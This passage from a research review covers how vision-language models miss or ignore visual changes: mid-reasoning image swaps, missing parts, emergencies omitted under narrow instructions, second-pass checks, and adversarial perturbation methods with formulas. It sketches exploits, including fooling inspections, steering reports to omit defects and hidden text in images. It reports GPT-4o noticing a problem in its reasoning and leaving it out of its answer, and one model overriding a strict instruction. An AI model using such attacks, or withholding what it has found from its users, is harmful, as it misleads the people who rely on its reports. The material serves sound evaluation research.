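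Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that alter the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked models with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size would alter their answer. They found changes below that size that led people to label the picture differently, so the models were certain to get those pictures wrong.

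Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training data. If a feature predicts the label but persists through image changes large enough to alter the correct label, a classifier can rely on that feature and become too invariant. They conclude that resisting both kinds of error requires new approaches.

### Encoders that confuse different pictures

A vision-language model (VLM) can lose a difference between two images before its language model processes them. Many VLMs have used CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so this training may give nearly identical codes to two pictures that differ only in that detail.

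According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Tong and colleagues found in 2024 that models built on CLIP gave wrong answers to basic questions about pairs of pictures that CLIP could not tell apart but people could. The models' errors included mistakes about orientation, counting and spatial relations.

That result came from an earlier generation of models. A 2026 test used pairs of pictures with an average CLIP similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical codes. The best model answered more than 80% of the questions about either picture correctly when it saw that picture alone. The test measured similarity with CLIP, not the models' own encoders, but the result shows that a recent VLM can still answer well when CLIP similarity is high. The same models did much worse when one picture replaced the other while they were reasoning.

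### Replacing the picture during reasoning

When VLMs reason in writing, they often produce sentences such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether such sentences lead the model to use the picture again. Their test, VisualSwap, has three steps:

1. The model receives a picture and a question and writes out its reasoning.
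2. The researchers replace the picture with a similar one that has a different correct answer. They keep the reasoning and add a sentence in which the model announces that it will check the figure again.
3. The software processes the whole input from the beginning, including the new picture, and the model continues the same reply.

In one example, an angle was 60° in the first diagram and 50° in the second, but the model kept calculating with 60°. In another, a purple cube became cyan, but the model still counted a purple cube.

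The researchers prepared 800 pairs, 200 from each of four sets of difficult questions, mostly in mathematics. The first picture in each pair was a copy that annotators had edited with an image generator, and the second was the original. Five volunteers compared 50 pairs each and found the relevant difference every time. This shows that the differences were visible, but it doesn't show that people would notice the swap, because the volunteers could compare the two pictures directly.

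All 15 open models did worse after the swap than when they saw the second picture alone. The average drop ranged from 18 to 60 percentage points. For four of the models, Shi and colleagues also tried ending the model's reply and adding a user message that asked it to check the image again. In the table, "Thinking" models are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models are their ordinary counterparts.

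| Model | Second picture alone | After the swap | After the swap and a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent starting figures for the largest Thinking model. One table lists 88.8% for the second picture, while another lists 88.8% for the first and 84.4% for the second. The figures in the table above are probably right, because the paper also states that the model solved 675 of the 800 first pictures, which is 84.4%. Even with the lower figure, the drop would be 50 points instead of 55.

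Of the 675 questions that this model had answered correctly with the first picture, it got 447 wrong after the swap. The similarity of the pictures does not fully explain these errors. When Shi and colleagues substituted a completely unrelated picture, the model detected the change in only 35.6% of cases, compared with 98.3% after a user's request. These detection rates are less certain than the accuracy scores because another AI model judged whether the change had been detected.

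The wording of the added sentence mattered little. The largest Thinking model averaged 36.5% across ten versions of the sentence. The figure was 35.3% when the picture was swapped at a point where the model had written such a sentence by itself, so the failure isn't a side effect of inserting an unnatural phrase.

### What a user's request changes

The user's request might work because it is unusual text, because it begins a new turn, or because of what it asks. Shi and colleagues tested these explanations separately with the largest Thinking model. Inserting an odd but meaningful warning about a mismatched image into the model's own reply raised accuracy from 34.1% to 47.8%. The markers that begin a new turn, with no text between them, raised it to 37.9%, and a string of random characters reduced it to zero. A meaningful request in a new turn raised it to 85.4%.

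The researchers then measured how much attention the model gave the picture. At every step, the attention weights over all the tokens add up to one, so the share on the visual tokens indicates how much the model draws on the picture at that step. They averaged this share over 100 cases, for the 100 tokens before and after the request or the model's own sentence.

| Model and layer | Share before and after the model's own sentence | Share before and after the user's request |
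|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, layer 21 | 2.54% → 4.98% | 1.80% → 6.49% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, layer 55 | 1.35% → 2.41% | 0.65% → 2.85% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, layer 57 | 0.81% → 1.20% | 0.50% → 1.21% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise that the share rose about twice as much after the user's request. But in the larger model, this is mostly because the share started lower in that condition. It ended at similar levels in both conditions, and at layer 57 the two were almost equal. A difference this small does little to explain why accuracy was 34% in one condition and 85% in the other.

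A direct intervention gives more convincing evidence. Doubling the attention weights on the visual tokens after the swap raised the 8B Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8% and the Instruct version's from 46.6% to 54.5%, so too little attention to the picture causes part of the failure. The Thinking model still fell short of the 67.5% it reached after a user's request. The researchers did not report this intervention for the larger models.

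### Why reasoning models did worse

Thinking models lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts in every family. Shi and colleagues describe the loss as nearly three times as large, but that applies only to the most extreme cases. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points and the ordinary version lost 17.9, a ratio of 2.7. In the other families and sizes, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7.

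Accuracy after the swap seems to fall as the inherited reasoning gets longer. On the geometry questions, the largest Thinking model normally scored 96.5%. It scored 58.5% when the researchers kept a quarter of the reasoning, 39.0% when they kept half, and 22.5% when they kept all of it. The more the model has written about the first picture, the more its next words follow from that text. The model scored 97.0% on the same questions when a user's request followed the full reasoning, so length alone does not prevent a correct answer.

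Larger models did not have smaller drops. Among the Qwen3-VL Thinking models, the drop was 39 points for the smallest and 55 for the largest, while the Instruct models lost about 20 points at every size. The largest Thinking model's bigger drop is partly due to its higher starting point, since the two ended at similar levels, 37% for the smallest and 34% for the largest.

### How far this resembles the door study

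Like the pedestrians in the door study, the models carry on as before after a replacement that is obvious to anyone who compares the two versions. But a pedestrian might have remembered the first man and compared him with the second. After the swap, the model has no trace of the first picture, because the software has recomputed everything from the second. It has only its own written reasoning, which treats the angle as 60°, so it would have to notice that this text conflicts with the new picture.

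The inherited text is also evidence about the image. In normal use, a picture doesn't change halfway through a reply, so what the model has already written about it is usually right. A student who found their own calculations beside a diagram would probably trust them too. Choice blindness may be a closer parallel than the door study, because in choice blindness experiments the experimenter presents a rejected photograph as the participant's own choice. In both cases, the false information seems to come from the observer's own earlier judgement.

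This defence is weaker once the model has written that it will check the figure. A real check should catch ordinary misreadings as well as swaps, and the results suggest that the model's checks often would not. The largest Thinking model got 125 questions wrong with the first picture. After the swap, it answered 45 of them correctly, repeated its error on 72 and made a new error on eight.

The failure would be hard to exploit in this form. Someone would have to swap the picture while keeping the model's unfinished reply, and the interfaces of closed models don't let users write inside a reply. This restriction also kept Shi and colleagues from running the full test on closed models. They could confirm only that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview coped well when the new picture came with a user's request, scoring 86.1% compared with its normal 88.5%. An agent may be less vulnerable because it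 usually receives each new screenshot as a separate message, which is more like a user's request than a swap in the middle of a reply, but nobody has established this for agents with long written histories.

### Where the change is lost inside the model

A picture can conflict with what a model learned in training, as well as with text the model wrote, which VisualSwap tests. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures, each an ordinary picture and a copy edited to change a familiar number, for example by giving an ostrich three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, gave the right count for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only six of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit.

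To find where the new count disappeared, the researchers trained a probe for each layer to read the count from the model's internal state just before it answers. In about half of the cases where the small model gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer assigned the correct number a probability above 50%. For a seven-billion-parameter model, this happened in 62.5% of such cases. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number.

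To test whether the model uses this information, Zhou and colleagues ran it on the ordinary picture but replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the edited picture. They then measured how far the scores shifted from the familiar count towards the edited one. Replacing the state in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. The shift was 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the end of the model's 36 layers. Most of the increase between layers 26 and 27 came from the attention step in layer 27.

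The intervention replaced the state of only the last token in the prompt. Later layers could still look up the ordinary number of legs in the unedited picture's visual tokens, which may partly explain why the early replacements did so little. The study also found a link between internal changes and answers in the late layers of two other models, but it tested cause and effect only in the smallest model. The models are small and dated, so the exact layers probably won't carry over to larger ones.

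The change can also affect a model's internal scores without being large enough to alter its answer. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked models whether a particular object was in a picture, and then replaced the object with an unrelated one. Six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers:

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

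The model answers "yes" when the margin is above zero. If p(yes) falls from 0.95 to 0.60 after the object disappears, the margin falls from 2.9 to 0.4, but the answer is still "yes". Lan and colleagues found partial drops like this, which resemble the effect of a poorly placed criterion in signal detection theory.

Models seem to keep reporting a hidden object because of the scene around it. When only the object's pixels were blacked out, models still said it was present in 67% to 94% of pictures from one benchmark. Blacking out a rectangle around the object lowered the range to 44% to 84%. A black patch shaped like a baseball glove is itself a clue, so the first test overstates how much models ignore the change. With no picture, accuracy fell to near chance, so the models were not relying on language alone.

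### Parts that models expect to see

Larger and more recent models also report seeing familiar parts that are missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) removed a part from each of 118 photographs, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models answered correctly 93% to 98% of the time with the original photographs. With the edited ones, they correctly chose "not visible" between 44.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 75.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of the time.

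With so few photographs, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, and Guo and colleagues stress that they wanted to show the problem exists, not to rank models. The models also made different errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually said that the missing part was hard to see, while Qwen 3.5 Flash called it clearly visible in 51.7% of cases.

More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting three models crop and adjust the picture changed their scores by about 4 points at most. In one case, a model's crop correctly showed that the aeroplane had no horizontal stabiliser, but the model concluded that the crop had cut it off.

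Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part. Most models improved by less than 17 points, which the researchers interpret as a refusal to accept outside evidence. But a real detector that they tested at its default setting found only 47.4% of the parts in the original photographs, and correctly reported nothing in 83.8% of the edited ones. A "not found" from such a detector is therefore about 1.6 times (0.838/0.526) as likely when the part is missing as when it is there. A model with this information would be right to give the report little weight.

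This blind spot is easier to exploit than VisualSwap because it requires control only of the picture. Someone who wanted an automated inspection to pass a machine without its safety guard could submit a photograph of the machine. The models noticed the missing part in roughly half to three quarters of cases, so a single photograph might fail, but submitting several would improve the odds.

### How strongly language outweighs the picture

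An observer who has two sources of information should trust the more precise one more. If the typical errors of the picture and the text are σₚ and σₜ, the best weight for the picture is:

w = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₜ²)

With a typical error of 0.1 for the picture and 0.05 for the text, w is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* tests six VLMs against this standard. Each model had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line from a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly. All six gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but they adjusted by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the middle of the range stated in the sentence. The text had a stronger effect here than in the tests with missing parts, but those tests used a question rather than a stated position that the model had reason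 to believe.

Expectations had a weaker effect on colour. When the researchers recoloured familiar objects, such as making a banana purple, the models reported the colour in the picture for 64% to 79% of the clear images. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of the right answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. As the researchers removed colour from the photographs, naming the object had a larger effect on five of the six models. It is reasonable to rely more on expectation when a picture is unclear, and people do it too.

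### Improvement on ordinary scenes

Models show these failures even though they have rapidly become better at describing pictures. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 pictures, half of them film scenes with complex social behaviour. The four older models described the film scenes worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions. The five newer ones, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the highest-ranked. Missed, misidentified and invented objects had almost disappeared. The newer models did equally well on 100 pictures that nobody had posted online, so they had not simply memorised the scenes.

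The remaining difference was that models sometimes relied on different parts of the picture than people did. When the researchers covered a third of each picture at a time, the third that most changed the description when hidden was not always the same for models and people. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that the models match people on all perceptual tasks, citing work by Tong and colleagues.

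Their result is compatible with the missing engines and three-legged ostriches. In ordinary scenes, a model's expectations usually match the picture, so relying on them improves the description. The edited pictures are designed to contradict those expectations, and newer models are not clearly better on them. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 57.6% and the older GPT-4o 58.5%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did considerably better than either.

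## Hazards that models omit when given a narrow task

Newer models described scenes almost as well as people did when researchers asked them about the whole picture. In practice, people often ask about one thing, such as a single spot on a scan. In June 2026, Shin adapted the gorilla experiment to test whether a narrow request makes a model leave out something urgent that it would mention if asked about the whole picture.

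### An emergency beside a lung nodule

The main experiment used text instead of images. Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight serious findings to make 64 radiology scenarios. In one, a tension pneumothorax, air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. Four models received each scenario with three different instructions:

- The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.
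- The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- The strict instruction asked for the nodule only and told the model to mention nothing else.

The table shows how often each model mentioned the emergency.

| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
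| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The figures for the two OpenAI models under the focused instruction are probably too low. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer mentioned the emergency, and they read only its first 1,500 characters. When Shin repeated the focused condition three weeks later and gave the judges the full answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the emergency 19% to 20% of the time, though the models may also have changed in those weeks. Even at these rates, they omitted about four in five emergencies, although they completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten.

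Shin also wrote 36 driving scenarios in which the instruction was about the vehicle ahead and the scene included a hazard outside that instruction, such as a child entering the road. The models mentioned the hazard 58% to 97% of the time under the focused instruction and 8% to 33% under the strict one. Shin thinks these hazards are harder to leave out because they are more conspicuous than the radiology findings.

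Another experiment varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the emergency. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the emergency 88% of the time, though the OpenAI models still never did. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the number of questions. In the gorilla experiment, by contrast, a harder counting task made people less likely to notice the gorilla, or at least no more likely.

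### Later models and one that overrode its instruction

Shin gave 24 of the radiology scenarios to three more capable models. All three always reported the emergency under the open instruction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in 0% to 9% of cases under the narrower instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 never did. But GPT-5 often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one. With no reports in nine comparisons, its true reporting rate under the focused instruction could be as high as 30%.

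Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reported the emergency 83% to 96% of the time under the narrower instructions. In one answer, it described the emergency as a finding it could not "ethically ignore". Shin then tried a harsher instruction, which forbade any other finding or safety caveat and said that mentioning one would count as failing the task. Opus 4.8 still reported the emergency in 96% of the scenarios, and in 92% to 100% in repeat runs.

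GPT-5's result suggests that reasoning before answering does not prevent the omission. Shin suspects that developers give different weight to following instructions and reporting dangers when training models, but has no evidence from inside the companies.

### A star on a chest scan

For the picture test, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to the lung area of chest images. The four models from the main experiment either counted the rib pairs or described everything they could see.

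Shin later audited the picture set and published its faults. Two of the 12 source images were duplicates, one was a labelled anatomical drawing and another was a photograph of X-ray equipment. The table gives Shin's results for the remaining eight X-ray images, with 16 marked versions for each object.

| Model | Star, counting ribs | Star, open | Disc, counting ribs | Disc, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
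| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 94% | 81% | 100% |

The open instruction gave the models a strong hint by asking for "anything unexpected or artificial". A plain request to describe the scan might have produced fewer reports of the object and therefore a smaller difference. The hint may also have encouraged guessing. GPT-4o claimed to see an artificial object in four of 11 images that had none, so some of its correct reports may have been lucky guesses. No model made such a claim while counting ribs.

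Two AI models judged the answers, including some of their own. Their judgements agreed closely, and removing Haiku's judgements of its own answers changed no rate by more than five percentage points. Shin, the paper's only author, checked samples of the judges' decisions but recommends that future studies use human experts.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Because Shin's measure counts only items that the model reported under the open instruction, the open rate is always 100% and the gap comes down to:

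gap = 1 − (share of those items that the model also reports under the task)

The share of objects that a model mentions in the open run but omits in the narrow run can never be negative, so random variation can only increase it. Suppose that a model mentions each object 80% of the time whatever the instruction. It will then mention only 80% of the objects from its open run in the narrow run. The measured gap would be 20 percentage points, although the instruction had no effect.

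A fair baseline would be a second run with the open instruction, scored the same way. Any gap between the two open runs would be due to chance and could be subtracted. Shin reports no such repeat for the main experiments.

Results from *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) suggest how large the chance gap could be. The researchers showed models pictures of everyday situations about to become dangerous and ran each picture 16 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the danger in 71% of the runs, but in all 16 runs for only 55% of the pictures. These figures imply that a model that had identified a danger once could miss it up to about 15% of the time in the next run with the same instruction. The gap would probably be smaller in Shin's main experiments, which used a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable.

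Chance cannot explain Shin's main results. In the text scenarios, the models reported almost every emergency under the open instruction, so analyzing only the reported ones excluded almost none. The picture test avoids the selection bias because its published gaps are differences between the two reporting rates over all the images. Haiku reported 14 of 16 stars under the open instruction and eight while counting ribs, a difference of 38 percentage points. Including only the 14 stars reported under the open instruction would give 6/14, or 43 points.

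If the differences came from random variation, the models should also have reported some objects only during the counting task. Across the eight combinations of model and object, they reported 76 objects only under the open instruction and none only while counting. The missing baseline matters more for small differences, such as the three discs that Sonnet omitted, and it would matter a great deal in a test with real abnormalities that models report less reliably.

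### The objection that models only follow instructions

A model that leaves out something nobody asked for may simply be following instructions. Shin replies that the same is true of people, who miss the gorilla because an experimenter told them to count passes. Shin cites a medical example in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked to rule out melanoma. On this view, people and models both acquire an attentional set by following instructions.

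The reply shows that an instruction causes both failures, but the experiments measure different things. Simons and Chabris asked viewers after the film whether they had noticed anything unusual. Shin's models counted the ribs and were not asked this. Someone who saw the gorilla clearly might also reply with just a number if asked only "How many passes?" A closer match would let the model count the ribs and then ask it, in the same conversation, whether the picture contained anything odd.

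The models would probably do well on that question, since they reported 81% to 100% of the objects in the separate open runs. A model may therefore have registered the star and left it out of its answer. Shin measures only what models write, so the results cannot show whether this happened, but they show the information was still available. People recover much less when asked again. In the experiments by Nartker and colleagues, people who denied noticing an object did only somewhat better than chance when asked about it.

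The objection is strongest against the strict instruction, which the models obeyed, and against the rib-counting task, where a star is irrelevant to the answer. It is much weaker against the focused instruction, because a doctor who asks a colleague for a detailed work-up of a nodule would expect to hear about a collapsed lung. Shin also argues that obedience makes the danger worse, because a model that follows a badly worded instruction exactly will leave out the emergency every time. This argument doesn't depend on the models' omissions resembling human inattentional blindness.

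That reliability also lets whoever writes the instruction exploit the omission. Someone who wanted an inspection report to leave out a defect could ask for an assessment of a different part and present the result as complete. Someone who controls only the picture would need another way to change the instruction, such as the hidden text that Trail of Bits placed in images. Shin's results suggest that Opus 4.8 would resist such wording better than the other models, at least for obvious emergencies, though nobody has tested it as a defence.

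### Problems that models notice but do not mention

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that models sometimes notice more than they report. They gave six models 654 pictures with requests that contained an unstated problem. A request might involve an object that wasn't in the picture or a web page that gave two different brands for the same lipstick, or it might be ambiguous or impossible to carry out. The table shows how often four of the models raised the problem unprompted, how often they answered correctly when asked about it directly, and how often they raised it when required to ask the user a question first.

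| Model | By itself | Asked directly | Required to ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 31% | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 65% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 43% | 63% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7% | 47% | 67% |

The direct questions are a weaker test than they seem because every request had a problem, so the right answer was always "no" for missing objects and always "yes" for contradictions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions, as a model that usually answered "no" would. The results for o3 are more convincing because it scored at least 75% on all four types of problem, two of which required "yes" and two "no".

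Yan and colleagues also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, and scored the reasoning and the answer separately. GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases but mentioned it in its final answer in only 17.7%. For o3 the difference was 14.5 points, almost all from contradictions. The four open models showed almost no difference, so when they failed to mention a problem, they usually hadn't identified it in their reasoning either.

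These problems concern the request itself, whereas Shin's emergencies were unrelated to the task. Still, GPT-4o's results show that a model can write down a problem and then leave it out of its answer. The gorilla experiment has no clear counterpart to this.

*MixRea* (2026) reaches a different conclusion, using 2,246 text-based multiple-choice questions whose best answers depend on both stated and implied information. The highest-scoring reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was consistent on only 42.8%. The researchers call this inattentional blindness, but attribute it mainly to difficulty in combining information from several sources. The benchmark does not first check that a model can report the implied information, so unlike Shin's design, it cannot distinguish omission from inability.

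Models also leave things out when nobody has narrowed the task. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), omissions outnumbered errors for 29 of 30 models, though the balance depended on the stage of care. During the initial work-up, models omitted 33.4% of the necessary decisions and got 0.3% wrong, while in staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models scored higher for harm through omission than for harm through the advice they gave. Comparing a narrow instruction with an open one therefore does not capture everything a model omits, because it may omit the same finding under both, and Shin's measure excludes such cases.

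### Second-pass checks

If the original information is still available, a second model can check it for what the answer left out. Shin tested this with GPT-4o mini, which mentioned none of the emergencies in 24 scenarios under the focused instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and was told to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It flagged the emergency in all 24, though with so few scenarios the true detection rate could be as low as 86%.

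A reviewer that raised an alert every time would also score 100%, so Shin ran the same check on 24 scenarios without an emergency. Sonnet raised a false alert in three of them (12%, 95% interval 4% to 31%). None of the three reported an emergency. One was a disagreement with the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and the other two were about missing statements that something was normal or unchanged.

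Even a 12% false-alert rate could cause problems in routine use. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 scans contain an emergency that the narrow report omits. The check would raise 10 correct alerts and about 124 false ones, so only one alert in 13 would be correct. Staff who see mostly false alerts may start to ignore all alerts.

Shin's scenarios were also easy to check, because each was short and stated the emergency in words. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI reviewers on the harder task of comparing a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often a reviewer scored a faulty note below a correct version of the same note, where 50% is chance. Across eight designs, reviewers did so 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when the fault was missing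 content. Rewording the instruction or letting several reviewers vote did not make them reliable.

Fox and colleagues built a different pipeline that identifies the missing fact and its severity, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. It still failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Their results suggest that a general request to find problems is not enough, and that the design of the check matters as well as the model.

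Discussion between models does not remove omissions either. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), omission accounted for 60.4% of the harmful answers from groups of models and 44.5% of those from single models. These are shares of harmful answers, so the groups did not necessarily omit more overall. They may have corrected wrong advice more often than they added what was missing.

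Shin did not test a second pass on images. The open runs suggest that it would recover most but not all of the stars and discs, and GPT-4o's false reports on unmarked scans suggest that it could raise more false alerts than a second pass on text. For video, a second pass over the same frames would miss a harmful clip that fell between them, so the reviewer would need to sample new frames.

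## Adversarial examples and why networks are sensitive to small perturbations

In most of the machine failures covered so far, a large difference, such as a missing aeroplane engine, doesn't change the model's answer. Adversarial examples show the opposite error, in which an attacker changes the model's answer by altering a picture too slightly for most people to notice. This blind spot is unusually easy to exploit because the attacker can calculate the alteration in advance.

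### How an attacker finds the perturbation

A colour picture reaches a classifier as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. Call the list x and the model's answer f(x). The attacker looks for a list of changes δ, the perturbation, that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The limit ε is the most that any single number may change. Image files usually store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to eight steps. In a targeted attack, the new answer must also be the one the attacker picked.

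Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such perturbations in 2013. They used a slow, general-purpose optimisation method, and found that many of the altered pictures also fooled a second network trained on different data. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Let J(x, y) be the model's loss when y is the correct label, and ∇ₓJ its gradient. The attacker moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

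x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence. After a change of 0.007 to each pixel value, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

One step is the best attack only if the gradient stays the same along the way. The iterated form takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the formula:

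xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

If a value moves more than ε from the original, the clip operation brings it back to that limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, starting from a small random perturbation. The steps add up to 20/255, so a value can reach the limit and still have steps left to move back if the gradient changes sign.

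Both methods need the model's gradient, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Without one, an attacker can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target model.

### The argument from linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by arguing that networks respond to their input in a nearly linear way. Suppose that a classifier with two categories computes a score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and that the score is the logarithm of the odds for the first category. A perturbation changes the score by the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. This sum is largest when every change has size ε and the same sign as its weight:

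largest change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 input values. If the average size of a weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the attack changes the score by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the classifier originally gave the first category a probability of 95%, its score was 2.9. The attack lowers the score to −3.0 and the probability to 5%.

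Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If all the weights have size 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, most of the products cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The attack moves the score about 390 times as far because all its changes push in the same direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with a purely linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the one-step attack, so the vulnerability does not require a deep network. (The limit was 0.25 per value, which is plainly visible on a photograph but leaves a digit readable.)

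Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that the number of inputs alone cannot be the cause. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples the inputs, but a classifier that gives the larger picture the same score needs weights a quarter of the size. The attack then moves the score by 602,112 × 0.0025/255, which is again 5.9. They also showed that some linear classifiers are not sensitive to small perturbations. On their account, a classifier is vulnerable when it gives weight to directions in which real pictures barely vary, since a small change in such a direction takes the picture outside the normal range.

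### The argument from too little data

A second explanation is that resisting perturbations takes far more training examples than ordinary classification. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued this in 2018 using a mathematical model of two categories whose examples scatter around opposite points. In one version, a single example was enough to classify new examples well, but learning to resist perturbations took roughly √n times as many, where n is the number of input values. For the 150,528 values above, √n is about 390.

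The evidence from real pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten categories. A network trained to resist attacks withstood them on nearly all of its training pictures but on fewer than half of new ones. Such a gap is a common sign of too little training data.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much extra training data improves robustness. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to create as many as 100 million more for each experiment, and trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Larger sets of better synthetic pictures improved robustness, but the curves they fitted levelled off at about 90% accuracy on attacked pictures, even for unlimited data of perfect quality. A shortage of data therefore helps explain why robustness is hard to learn, but not why ordinary networks rely on fragile patterns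 in the first place.

### Predictive features that people do not use

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are sensitive to small perturbations because they rely on patterns that people ignore. They call a feature "useful" if it is correlated with the correct label, and "robust" if it stays correlated after the worst perturbation within a set size limit. Pictures contain many faint patterns that are useful but not robust, and training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

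"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) reports a test of whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about a picture's category. The researchers perturbed each training picture until a network gave it a chosen wrong category, then relabelled the picture with that category. To a person, the new labels would look wrong. In one version, every category had a fixed wrong label, so a new network that learned the visible content of these pictures would get ordinary test pictures wrong. The new network got 44% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the categories.

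A 2019 example from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues shows how a network can gain accuracy from such patterns. Suppose one input identifies a cat or a dog correctly 95% of the time, and 10,000 others each average +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each weak input is nearly useless alone, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak input by 0.06 in the wrong direction reverses that sign, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input scores 95% with or without the attack, so in this example the robust classifier is about five points less accurate on unaltered inputs.

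Preetum Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues with a counterexample in 2019. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on the relabelled pictures learned nothing useful about ordinary ones. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit real patterns in the data, while others exploit quirks of a single network.

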